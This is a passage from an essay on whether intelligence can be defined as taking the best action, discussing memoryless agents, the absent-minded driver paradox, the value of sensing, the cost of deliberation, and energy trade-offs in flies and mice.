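After a failed move to the right, the percepts so far imply that the robot is at the right end, so the best action under the strict definition is to go left. The robot without memory received those percepts but did not keep them, so it falls short of the best action given its percept history, even though no program could make that machine do better. In Russell and Subramanian's formal scheme, a policy takes the whole percept history as input, while a program works from the latest percept and an internal state. The scheme thus treats sensors as part of the environment and memory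 as part of the agent, so the reply to the objection about sensors does not cover memory.

If "best" is relative to whatever the agent still remembers, as a defender might say instead, the definition no longer distinguishes good robots from hopeless ones. In 100 trips, the robot with *p* = 3/4 and a 0.9 chance of starting at the left end makes about 120 moves from the left end (90 trips at 4/3 moves each) and 40 from the right end (10 trips at 4 moves each). When it is about to move, the chance that it is at the left end is therefore 120/160 = 3/4. If it goes right now and uses its usual *p* afterwards, it can expect to take 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (1 + 4) = 2 more steps. If it goes left, it can expect 0.75 × (1 + 4/3) + 0.25 × 1 = 2. The two actions are equally good, so either counts as best. Yet a robot that always went right would stay at the right end forever on one trip in ten, and one that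 always went left would be stuck at the left end on the other nine. One has to evaluate the whole policy to see what is wrong with either robot.

### What researchers have proved about memoryless agents

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studies agents like this one, which choose each action from the latest percept alone. One of its examples has two actions and two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action brings an equal penalty and leaves the agent where it is. The actions swap roles between the states.

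If the reward and the penalty are 1 point each, an agent that can see its state earns 100 points in 100 steps. An agent that repeats one action earns at most 1 point on its first step and then loses 99. An agent that chooses at random averages 0. An agent that alternates between the actions earns at least 98, because it can choose wrongly only once, but it has to remember which action it took last. Singh and colleagues point out that increasing the reward and penalty can make all these gaps arbitrarily large, so confusing just two states can reduce an agent's score by any amount.

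They also found that an agent that can't see its state may have no policy that is best from every starting point. In another of their examples, two starting points lead to two states that look the same to the agent. One action gains 100 in the first state and loses 100 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Any change in the policy that helps from one starting point therefore hurts from the other. This can't happen when the agent can see its state, because some policy is then best from every state.

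Judging which policy is best overall requires deciding how much each situation counts. Singh and colleagues prefer to weight situations by how often they occur, which amounts to maximising the average reward per step. They think that weighting situations by how likely the agent is to start in them gives the start too much importance in a task that never ends. They admit that their definition of an optimal policy is "somewhat arbitrary", because the only reason to restrict it to fixed memoryless policies is to save computation.

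Even after someone has chosen the weights, the best memoryless policy can be hard to find. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. Kaelbling, Littman and Andrew Moore add in a survey (1996) that even the best mapping from percepts to actions may perform very badly. In their example of an agent looking for a printer, every deterministic memoryless policy takes an infinite number of steps on average.

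An agent with a little memory still fits this framework. *My Brain is Full* (2013) shows that a policy with *k* memory states is equivalent to a memoryless policy in a larger environment, where each state combines a state of the world with a state of the memory. For the corridor robot with one bit, the larger environment has states such as "left end, bit off" and "left end, bit on", and setting the bit becomes one of the robot's actions. The designer then has to choose what the robot should record as well as where it should go.

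### The absent-minded driver

In the corridor, recalculating at the moment of action gave a tie. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) made famous a case in which recalculating seems to give a reason to abandon the best plan. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

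If the driver can't randomise, he can never get home, so he should plan to continue at every exit and take the payoff of 1. If he can, let *p* be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3.

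Now he reaches an exit. Under his plan he always comes to the first exit, and he comes to the second on two trips out of three, so the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. He asks himself which probability *r* of continuing would be best from now on, including at the second exit if he hasn't reached it yet:

$$0.6\,(4r - 3r^2) + 0.4\,(r + 4(1-r)) = 1.6 + 1.2r - 1.8r^2$$

This is highest at *r* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 gives only 1.6. He seems to have good reason to change his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit.

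Following this advice makes him worse off, because a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 gets an average payoff of *V*(1/3) = 1, no more than if he never turned off. The advice also changes once he adopts it. With 1/3 as his rule, the probability that he is at the first exit rises to 3/4, and the same calculation then gives 1/2. The only rule that the calculation leaves unchanged is to continue with probability 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein state as exiting with probability 5/9. Its average payoff is about 1.19.

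Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency, although the driver weighs different things in the bar and on the road. They argue that at an exit he controls only what he does there, and that he will reason the same way at the other exit. He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and compare his two options at this one. Turning off is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Neither is better, so he has no reason to depart from his plan of continuing with probability 2/3.

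The plan is worth 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an exit, although the driver has received no good news on the road. Over nine typical trips, the driver turns off at the first exit three times, gets home twice and reaches the motel four times, for a total payoff of 12, or 4/3 per trip. Six of those trips reach both exits, so the nine trips include fifteen arrivals at an exit. An average over arrivals counts each of those six trips twice, and they are the only ones with a payoff above zero, so the average rises to 24/15 = 1.6.

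### How far the reply goes

In the reply by Aumann and colleagues, continuing and turning off are worth the same because the driver puts the chance of being at the first exit at 0.6. He could instead give each possible trip the probability it had in the bar and divide that equally among the exits he reaches on it. He would then put the chance of being at the first exit at 2/3, and continuing would be worth 5/3 against 4/3 for turning off, so he would again want to leave his plan. However, Piccione and Rubinstein show that someone who forms beliefs this way will accept bets that lose money on average, which is a good reason to prefer 0.6.

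An inferior plan can be stable too. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person makes two choices in a row and forgets the first before making the second. The best plan is to go right both times, but going left both times also passes the test, because changing only one of the choices makes things worse. Wei Dai points out in a blog post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, that the test can also leave the driver with no stable choice. Suppose he has no means of randomising. If his rule is to continue, each exit is equally likely to be the first, so turning off is worth 2 on average and continuing is worth 1. If his rule is to turn off, he must be at the first exit, where continuing is worth 4 and turning off is worth 0. Whichever rule he has, he would do better to break it, although the best plan is to continue.

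Stability also depends on how the driver forgets. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board considers variants in which the situations the driver cannot tell apart do not divide into separate groups. For example, he might recognise the first exit when he reaches it but, at the second, be unable to rule out that he is at the first. In such cases the best plan can fail the test.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein call the reply's premises plausible but see no compelling reason to accept only those. They ask why a driver who is about to change his mind at this exit should assume that he won't do the same at an identical one.

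Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, treat the driver as uncertain about the time as well as about where he will end up, and conclude that he should continue with a probability of about 0.53. They argue that only this choice protects him from a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The same figure maximises the average payoff per arrival, (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), when the probability of being at the first exit varies with *p*. A reader's comment under Wei Dai's post had already derived this result and explained why the driver should not use it. The formula is right for bets offered separately at each exit, but it counts the payoff twice on trips that reach the second exit, and the driver is paid only once per trip. If he follows it, he earns about 1.28 per trip, against 1.33 for the original plan.

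I think the comment is right about what the driver should do, given the payoffs in the story. Piccione and Rubinstein also call keeping to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they doubt whether reasoning at the exit can lead him to it. We need to settle that question if we define intelligence by the expected utility of each action at the time, but we can leave it open if we define intelligence by the quality of the driver's plan.

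Piccione and Rubinstein note that this driver's problem doesn't require amnesia. Someone at the seventeenth exit may remember every earlier exit perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the seventeenth. An organisation faces the same problem if it has to give all its agents one simple instruction to follow wherever they are.

### How much a sensor can help

If the driver could move a coin from one pocket to the other at the first exit, he would get home every time, and his average payoff would rise from 4/3 to 4. A sensor that distinguished the exits would have the same effect. Either way, he needs a single bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question.

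There is a limit to what such a bit can do. Suppose parts arrive on a turntable in one of four equally likely orientations, and a robot has to leave each part facing north by turning the table any number of quarter turns. Without a sensor, it succeeds one time in four whatever it does. With one bit from a sensor that reports whether the part lies along the north–south line or across it, the robot can succeed half the time, and with the two bits needed to report the exact orientation, it can succeed every time.

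Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a general version of this limit in 2000. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally likely orientations, 1 bit for two and 0 when the orientation is certain. If *H* is the entropy of the thing under control, then

$$H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}} \le D + I$$

Here *I* is the information the sensor reading carries about the initial state, and *D* is the largest reduction in entropy any fixed action can produce without a sensor. The reading reduces the uncertainty by *I* on average. For each reading, the agent takes some fixed action, which can reduce the remaining uncertainty by at most *D*. Someone who sees the result without knowing the reading is at least as uncertain as someone who knows it.

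On the turntable, *D* is zero because a quarter turn moves every orientation to a different one and the four remain equally likely, so all the improvement must come from the sensor. If the sensor distinguishes north–south from east–west correctly only 89 per cent of the time, it provides about half a bit of information, and at least 1.5 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty remain.

In other tasks an agent can do without a sensor. A robot that doesn't know which cell of a four-cell corridor it is in can try to move left three times. Wherever it started, it will end up in the leftmost cell, because the wall stops it from going further. This removes 2 bits of uncertainty without any sensing.

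The bound concerns uncertainty, and a bit of information doesn't add a fixed amount of utility. A camera may deliver millions of bits about the wallpaper that are useless for the task. The value of a useful bit also depends on the rest of the agent. In the three-cell corridor, with a 0.9 chance of starting at the left end, a sensor reading that took no steps and showed which end the robot was at would save the robot without memory 0.6 steps on average (1.6 − 1). It would save the robot with one bit of memory only 0.1 steps (1.1 − 1), because that robot can find this out by bumping into the wall.

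### Looking as an action

Taking a reading usually requires time or energy, because a robot may have to stop, turn its head, switch on a lamp or power its sensors. Suppose that in the corridor a look takes as long as a fifth of a step. With a 0.9 chance of starting at the left end, the robot without memory does better to look first and then move (1.2 steps) than to choose at random (1.6). The robot with one bit of memory should move without looking, which takes 1.1 steps instead of 1.2. If the starting chances are equal, the robot with one bit should look first, because it would otherwise take 1.5 steps.

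Singh and colleagues mention a proposal by Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard for robots that choose their percepts in a similar way. Such a robot takes perceptual actions to collect several sensor readings, then selects one to represent the state of the environment.

The relative definition can cover all this by counting looks as available actions and subtracting their drawbacks from their benefits, as it did for the agent that crossed a road without looking. But the agent then has to work out whether each look is worthwhile, which brings back the regress objection.

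If an agent has perfect memory and unlimited computing power and gives up nothing to look, looking can never lower its expected utility, because it can always ignore what it sees. An agent that forgets has no such guarantee. Board shows, using his variants of the absent-minded driver problem, that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

### Which objections the relative definition answers

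If the critic means only that the best action depends on an agent's sensors, the definition still holds. Its defenders have to specify what the agent perceives, its prior probabilities and the resources it uses to look, but they don't need a new meaning of "best".

The objection from memory refutes the definition in its original form, which evaluates an agent using percepts the agent no longer has. By that standard, the robot without memory fails in the corridor and the driver fails at the second exit, no matter how good the robot's design or the driver's plan is. Evaluating them by what they still remember does not solve the problem, since it gives a tie in the corridor and no stable answer for the driver without a coin.

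Judging the whole policy gives sensible answers. By this standard, the corridor robot should go right with probability 3/4, and the highway driver should continue with probability 2/3, or always continue if he has no coin. But a defender who adopts this standard no longer defines intelligence by the best action, and must say which policies a given memory can support and how much weight each starting situation gets. For the corridor robot, lowering the chance of a left-end start from 0.9 to 0.5 changes the best probability of going right, *p*, from 3/4 to 1/2.

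## Limits of time and the cost of deliberation

An agent with perfect sensors and a perfect memory can still act too late. Suppose the delivery robot's timetable implies that the drawbridge is down at 9:00 and goes up at 9:10, but the robot needs 8 minutes to work this out. At 9:00 the canal path is the best route, because it takes 10 minutes and the road takes 20. The robot has its answer at 9:08, too late to cross before the bridge goes up, so the canal path now takes 40 minutes. If the robot follows its answer, it arrives at 9:48, whereas it would have arrived at 9:20 if it had taken the road at 9:00 without thinking.

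The robot could instead have asked which route would be best for a 9:08 departure. It would then have taken the road and arrived at 9:28, 8 minutes later than if it had taken the road at once. So even an answer that allows for the delay is worth less than the same answer reached immediately.

### Perfect, calculative and metalevel rationality

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) opens with a puzzle that the statistician Leonard Savage posed in 1967. Someone has to bet on a distant digit of π. Expected utility theory assumes that people know everything that follows from what they already know. Every digit follows from the definition of π, so according to the theory this person should name the right digit. But computing it may cost more than the bet is worth.

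If the prize is $10 and the calculation costs $12, a perfectly rational agent names the correct digit at once and wins $10. I. J. Good called this type I rationality. An agent with calculative rationality eventually returns the choice that was best when it began to think, so it calculates the digit, collects the $10 and ends up $2 worse off. A sensible person guesses, which costs nothing and wins $1 on average.

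Good's type II rationality takes the cost of deliberation into account, in an attempt to capture what is sensible about guessing. Russell and Subramanian call it metalevel rationality, because the agent chooses among its own computations as well as its actions. In their account, such an agent finds the best combination of a series of computations and an action, where the computations must select the action. In a chess game with a time limit for each move, it runs whichever search leads to the best move within that limit.

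This reading has the odd consequence that the best search is one that ends on the right move, even by luck. Russell and Subramanian remark that a type II chess player would usually make the same move as a type I player, but only by accident, since a longer search might have led it to abandon the move. Likewise, the best way to bet on π is to guess correctly without calculating. We can say that one guess is as good as another only if we judge guesses by the agent's own uncertainty about mathematics, and a perfectly rational agent has no such uncertainty.

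### Three procedures and a deadline

In an example from Russell and Subramanian, the best way to decide depends on the time available. An agent has three decision procedures, which all take the same percept and recommend an action. The quick procedure takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, meaning its recommendation would earn 0.2 on average if the agent could act on it immediately. The medium procedure takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The agent earns nothing if it has no recommendation by the deadline.

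| Condition | Quick alone | Medium alone | Slow alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at 3 seconds | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deadline at 6 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deadline at 8 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| No deadline, each second costs 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Deadline at a random time from 0 to 10 seconds | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

When the agent knows the deadline, it should run the best single procedure that finishes in time. It should run the quick one if the deadline is 3 seconds, the medium one if it is 6 and the slow one if it is 8. Running the quick procedure first as a precaution can make the agent miss the 8-second deadline, because the quick and slow procedures together take 9 seconds.

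If there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by 0.05, the slow procedure is best, with a net score of 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35. Each procedure's quality happens to be a tenth of its running time in seconds, so the slow one stays ahead until the deduction reaches 0.10 per second. Above that, every procedure has a negative net score.

Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and that the agent then acts on the best recommendation it has. If it runs all three procedures in order, the quick one finishes at 2 seconds and the medium one at 7. The slow one would finish at 14, which is always too late. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the agent earns on average

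$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

The slow procedure alone earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. But the medium procedure alone also earns 0.25, so with these numbers a sequence is no better than the best single procedure. If the quick procedure had a quality of 0.3, the sequence would earn 0.30 and no single procedure would earn more than 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian applied the same method to a simulated mail sorter. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine has to read the zip code on each one and send it to a bin before the next arrives. It scores 1 for the right bin and 0 for a wrong one. It can also send letters it can't read to a reject bin, which scores no worse than a wrong bin. The machine can choose from 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Slower networks are more accurate. A 1-second network reads 59 per cent of zip codes correctly, a 2-second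 network 83 per cent and a 5-second network 99 per cent.

The best single network and the best sequence of networks both scored highest when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7 per cent higher than the single network on the same hardware. It rejected fewer letters because a fast network had usually produced some answer before the next letter arrived. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular. These results depend on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed, and the real sorter that inspired the example used only one network.

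### Deciding how long to think

The sorter spends no time choosing its sequence of networks, because its designers choose it before the first letter arrives. An agent that has to choose for itself uses some of its time to do so. Suppose it has the same three procedures and a deadline at 7.5 seconds. The slow procedure is best and earns 0.7. But if the agent takes 1 second to compare the three, it has only 6.5 seconds left, and the most it can earn is 0.5. It should have skipped the comparison, but deciding whether to compare also takes time.

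Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes the regress objection as a ladder of decision problems. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can also choose how to deliberate about it, how to choose a way of deliberating, and so on without end. If each level takes at least some minimum time, nobody can get through them all, so deliberation can't guarantee the best choice.

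The argument is sound within its limits, but people can make the best choice without any guarantee of doing so. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, points out that in economic theory a choice is rational if it is in fact the best one, whether or not the agent calculated anything. A traveller may do well to copy a better-informed companion without thinking much about it. Doyle calls such choices implicitly rational. Similarly, an agent that ran the slow procedure out of habit would get the full 0.7 with 7.5 seconds available, but nothing with 6 seconds.

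In daily life everyone stops deliberating at some level. According to *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), the problem is to explain why it is rational to stop there. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some level a person should satisfice, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it. Thorstad replies that the person still has to set the standard and choose the order in which to examine the options, and could deliberate about both.

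### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman asked whether economists can consistently describe people with limited rationality as choosing the best decision procedure. If people choose actions imperfectly because thinking is hard, it seems odd to assume that they choose procedures perfectly.

In Lipman's example, an agent can take either $100 or a mystery payment, which is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can read the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Lipman treats this as uncertainty between two states of the world, even though one of them is logically impossible, and computation as a way of ruling out impossible states. If the agent thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the number is prime, the mystery payment is worth 0.6 × 200 = $120. With a reliable test, the agent could expect 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 = $160, so it should be willing to pay up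 to $40 for the test.

But the agent may not know how long a test would take, or whether its calculator can do one. This uncertainty adds options, such as buying a book of algorithms, and the agent may be unsure about those too. Lipman looked for a set of options that stops growing because it already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about that same set. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

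Adding levels doesn't generally lead to a fixed point, even after infinitely many. Consider a procedure that does one computation about the actions, then one about the procedures for choosing actions, then one about the procedures for choosing those, and so on. It belongs to no finite level, but becomes available once all the finite levels have been added. Lipman therefore extended the construction using the transfinite ordinals, which continue counting past infinity. He proved that it then always reaches a fixed point, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about in a single computation. At that point, he argues, the agent must choose whatever it perceives as best, since nothing else could explain its choice.

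The agent doesn't have to climb all these levels itself, because the economist builds them to describe the agent. The proof shows that a suitable description exists but not how to construct it. Some uncertainty also remains, because no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself. Thorstad doubts that such elaborate problems have much to do with the ones limited agents face, since each extra level takes more effort to solve and soon brings little benefit.

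In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin considers the same regress when asking whether optimising makes an agent rational. According to Thorstad, Mongin found that a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same action in every state of the world. That would usually be irrational, because the agent would be ignoring its evidence.

The larger difficulty for a definition of intelligence is that Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given and allows that they may be "totally inaccurate". An agent that believes a coin toss reveals whether a number is prime will toss a coin, because it perceives that as the best action. Lipman shows how to describe a limited agent as optimising without contradiction, but in this sense a foolish agent optimises as well as an intelligent one.

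### Stopping in practice

Engineers have found ways to stop deliberation at a reasonable point without solving the regress. One is an anytime algorithm, which has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it and improves that answer if it gets more time. Many chess programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, and keep the best move from the last search they finished. An agent that runs the quick, medium and slow procedures in order works similarly. It has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds, 0.5 after 7 and 0.7 after 14, though the slow procedure alone would have reached 0.7 in half the time.

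If nobody interrupts, the agent needs some other way to decide when to stop. It can estimate what a further computation is worth:

$$\text{value of computing} = E[U(\text{choice afterwards})] - U(\text{choice now}) - \text{cost of the time}$$

*E* is the average over the computation's possible results. Suppose a chess player thinks that move A gives a 60 per cent chance of winning and move B gives 50 per cent. Searching B further has a 25 per cent chance of raising its estimate to 80 per cent and a 75 per cent chance of lowering it to 40. The player would switch to B only if its estimate rose, so the average chance of winning after the search is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 per cent. The search is worth doing if the time it takes reduces the chance of winning by less than 5 percentage points. A search that could only move B's estimate to 45 or 55 per cent would be worthless, because A would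 still be ahead.

Russell describes this approach as doing the computations that are likely to improve the decision fastest. It explains why a player shouldn't spend time working out how to exploit a stupid reply that the opponent is unlikely to make. He says he got very good results by using it to control the search in game-playing programs.

Since the estimate takes time, it has to be quick and rough. It can also mislead an agent that considers one computation at a time. Suppose a player is choosing between moves A and B, and B is better only if it survives two different replies. Checking either reply alone may never change the player's choice, so each check looks worthless, even though the two together could reveal the better move. Russell and Subramanian call such methods useful but see no reason to suppose they are optimal.

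### Does a limited agent have a rational action?

Russell draws a much stronger conclusion, that "with a bounded system there is no notion of rational action that makes sense".

1. The rational action is the one that maximises expected utility.
2. A limited agent often cannot calculate which action that is.
3. When it cannot, the question of what it should do has no answer.
4. Therefore no action is rational for the agent in those cases.

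The third premise doesn't follow from the second. Lipman's 500-digit number is either prime or not, so one of the two payments is larger whether or not anyone has checked, and the agent is able to take either. Similarly, the agent can say any of the ten digits, and one of them wins the bet on π, but the agent can't tell which one. Russell and Subramanian relied on this distinction themselves. They defined the perfectly rational policy without mentioning any machine, and then said that usually no program on a given machine can carry it out. That statement would be meaningless if the policy were meaningless.

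A defender of Russell could reply that "rational" means more than "best". Nobody calls a person irrational for naming the wrong digit of π, so a rational action must be one that the agent could reasonably have been expected to find. But a limited agent can also act rationally in this sense, by taking the action with the highest expected utility given all its uncertainty, including its uncertainty about mathematics. If Lipman's agent gives the number a 40 per cent chance of being prime and has no time for a test, it should take the mystery payment, which is worth $120 to it, over the $100. This leaves open whether 40 per cent was a reasonable figure and whether the agent should have kept some time for a test.

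Thorstad goes further and judges every action separately from the deliberation behind it. He imagines a traveller who will take the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Herbert Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, and her booking would meet that standard. Thorstad thinks her procedure was rational but her booking was not, and that she would probably change it if someone pointed out the other room.

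He makes the same point with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many highly intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Someone who bets on 10 cents has made a bad bet, even though leaving most quick hunches unchecked may be a good policy, because checking them all would take too long.

Russell's argument therefore shows that a limited agent often cannot identify the best action, not that there is none. This weaker conclusion is enough for his purpose as a designer. No one can build a machine that always takes the best action if no program can do so, so he looks for the best program instead. The conclusion also counts against the strict definition of intelligence, because someone who makes the best bet on the digit of π by luck is no more intelligent than someone who guesses wrong.

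### Speed and accuracy in experiments

In some simple tasks an experimenter can calculate the best amount of deliberation and see how close people come to it without calculating. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, gave people long series of choices between two alternatives, with a delay between each response and the next choice. They assumed that a person accumulates noisy evidence until the balance in favour of one alternative reaches a threshold, and then responds. A higher threshold makes the person slower but more accurate. The number of rewards per second is

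$$RR = \frac{1 - ER}{DT + T_0 + D + ER \times D_p}$$

where *ER* is the proportion of errors, *DT* the average decision time, *T*<sub>0</sub> the time needed to see the stimulus and press the key, *D* the delay before the next choice, and *D*<sub>p</sub> any extra delay after an error. The table applies their model to an invented task in which *T*<sub>0</sub> and *D* add up to 2 seconds and errors bring no extra delay.

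| Threshold | Correct | Decision time | Rewards per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (guess at once) | 50% | 0 s | 15.0 |
| Best | 82% | 0.38 s | 20.7 |
| Twice the best | 95% | 1.08 s | 18.6 |

In this task, someone who wants the most rewards per minute should accept being wrong nearly one time in five. Under the model, the best average decision time never exceeds about a fifth of the total delay (*D* + *D*<sub>p</sub> + *T*<sub>0</sub>), however hard the task is. If the task is hopeless, the best policy is to guess and move on.

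In two experiments, Bogacz and colleagues found that participants were on average slower and more accurate than they should have been to maximise their reward rate. The 30 to 50 per cent who earned the most behaved as the theory predicts, for example by raising their thresholds when the delays were longer. But people with thresholds near the optimum tend to earn more, so the good fit among the top earners partly results from how the researchers selected them. Bogacz and colleagues suggest that the others may value accuracy for its own sake, or may be allowing for their uncertain sense of time. People who are unsure of their timing have reason to err towards caution. In the invented task, doubling the threshold from its best value loses 10 per cent of the rewards, while lowering it by the same amount, to zero, loses more than a quarter.

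What people try to maximise also depends on the experiment. For the first experiment in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) recruited 133 students and analysed the results of 101. Most of those excluded had answered less than 60 per cent of trials correctly. The students watched 40 dots on a screen and had to say whether four of them were moving together towards the top left or the top right. A message followed each response, lasting half a second if the response was correct and 1.5 seconds if it was wrong, and the next trial began after a further half-second. Each student did 20 blocks of either 60 seconds or 40 trials. The researchers told about half of the students to earn as many points per minute as they could, and gave the rest no particular goal.

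| Group | Correct answers per second, told to maximise points per minute | Correct answers per second, no stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| 60-second blocks | 0.379 | 0.333 |
| 40-trial blocks | 0.396 | 0.404 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude from their experiments that people optimise their reward rate at least as well with a fixed number of trials as with a fixed time. Many researchers had expected the opposite. When the number of trials is fixed, participants get the most correct answers in total by taking as long as necessary over each trial, but they get the most per minute by hurrying. A very slow participant would look too cautious when judged by reward rate, but could still be maximising their total.

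Other studies differ on how close people come to the optimum. Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015) found in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* that people who combined information from more than one sense achieved near-optimal reward rates. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* reports that animals sometimes find the best trade-off between speed and accuracy, while humans are mostly too cautious. Taylor and colleagues cite experiments in which practice and feedback brought people closer to the best trade-off, and others in which people became too cautious as the task got harder, even though gathering more evidence is worth less when the evidence is poor. According to *Of monkeys and men*, people may be maximising a combination of reward rate and accuracy. If so, some participants who looked suboptimal were pursuing a different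 utility function from the one the experimenters used to judge them.

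## Limits of energy

Looking, thinking and moving use energy as well as time, and an agent usually draws the energy for all three from one store. Suppose the delivery robot's battery holds 600 kilojoules and a delivery uses 20, whichever route it takes. Checking the drawbridge first raises the average utility of a delivery from 40 to 44, but the detour and the camera use another 10 kilojoules. If the robot never checks, one charge lasts for 30 deliveries, with a total utility of 1,200. If it always checks, it makes only 20 deliveries, with a total of 880.

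The objection from energy generalises this case.

1. An agent's sensing, computing and moving draw on one limited store of energy.
2. Energy that the agent spends on doing one task better is not available for anything else.
3. The behaviour that scores best on a task can therefore be worse for the agent as a whole.
4. So a definition that equates intelligence with the best score on a task misjudges an agent that saves its energy.

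A defender of the definition can accept all this and score the robot over a whole battery charge instead of on each delivery. The formula for perfect rationality already allows this, because its utility function covers whole courses of events, including those in which the battery runs flat. Scoring this way accounts for the energy the robot uses to look and move, but not the energy it uses to compute. If the planning software drains the battery, the strict definition leaves out that drain, just as it leaves out thinking time.

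In *Reductio ad Absurdum*, Thórisson argues that a theory of intelligence can't ignore limits on time and energy, because those limits are the reason intelligence exists. With unlimited time, he says, an agent could solve any problem by searching every possibility and wouldn't need to be intelligent. He makes the same claim about energy but gives little separate argument for it. Experiments on animals provide better evidence about energy.

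### The price of a faster eye

Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, compared the same type of light-sensing cell in four species of fly. They put electrodes into cells in intact retinas and showed each cell the same flickering light many times. They took the average response as the signal and the variation around it as the noise, and from these calculated how much information the cell transmitted. They estimated its energy use from the electrical currents across its membrane, since the cell uses energy to pump back the ions that leak through.

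In bright light, the cells of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* transmitted about 200 bits per second, and those of a large flesh fly about 1,100. The most informative cells transmitted roughly five times as much information as the least informative but used about 25 times as much energy, or about five times as much per bit. When the cells transmitted information at equal rates, the difference in energy per bit was about tenfold, because a high-capacity cell uses a lot of energy even when it transmits little. In complete darkness, all four types still used a fifth to a quarter of the energy they used in daylight.

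Niven and colleagues call their estimate of how steeply energy use rises preliminary because it is based on only four species. Their energy figures also come from an electrical model, though for the blowfly the model agrees closely with measurements of oxygen use. They infer that natural selection acts against eyes that are better than a fly needs. The recordings support the first two premises of the objection, but nobody tested whether a fruit fly would be worse off with a flesh fly's eyes.

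Comparisons between flies can also depend on whether information is measured per second or per impulse. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* reports that one visual neuron carries 20 per cent more information per second in blowflies than in flesh flies. But the neuron fires about 45 per cent more often in blowflies, so it carries more information per impulse in flesh flies.

### Hungry mice and starving flies

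An animal can also change how much energy it uses. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022), Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks until they weighed 15 per cent less. The mice ate their fill before each recording, so that the results would reflect long-term scarcity rather than momentary hunger. Neurons in the visual cortex fired as often as in well-fed mice but used 29 per cent less energy on the excitatory currents that drive them. The neurons were also less selective, responding to a 32 per cent wider range of line orientations.

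The researchers tested whether this affected behaviour by having 13 well-fed and 15 food-restricted mice swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. The groups did equally well when the patterns differed by 10 degrees. At 7.5 degrees, the food-restricted mice did significantly worse. At 5 degrees, the difference between the groups was not significant.

When the researchers gave the restricted mice leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, their neurons became as selective as those of well-fed mice, even though the food restriction continued. The mice seem to have been saving energy rather than simply running out of fuel for sharp vision, but the study did not test whether this helped them survive.

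The effect may also be weaker in females. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, reports that female mice lost the same share of their weight as males, but neither their visual selectivity nor their cortical energy use changed significantly. Selectivity fell by 13 per cent in females and 27 per cent in males, so females may still show a smaller effect. The male recordings came from the earlier work, so they are not an independent replication of it.

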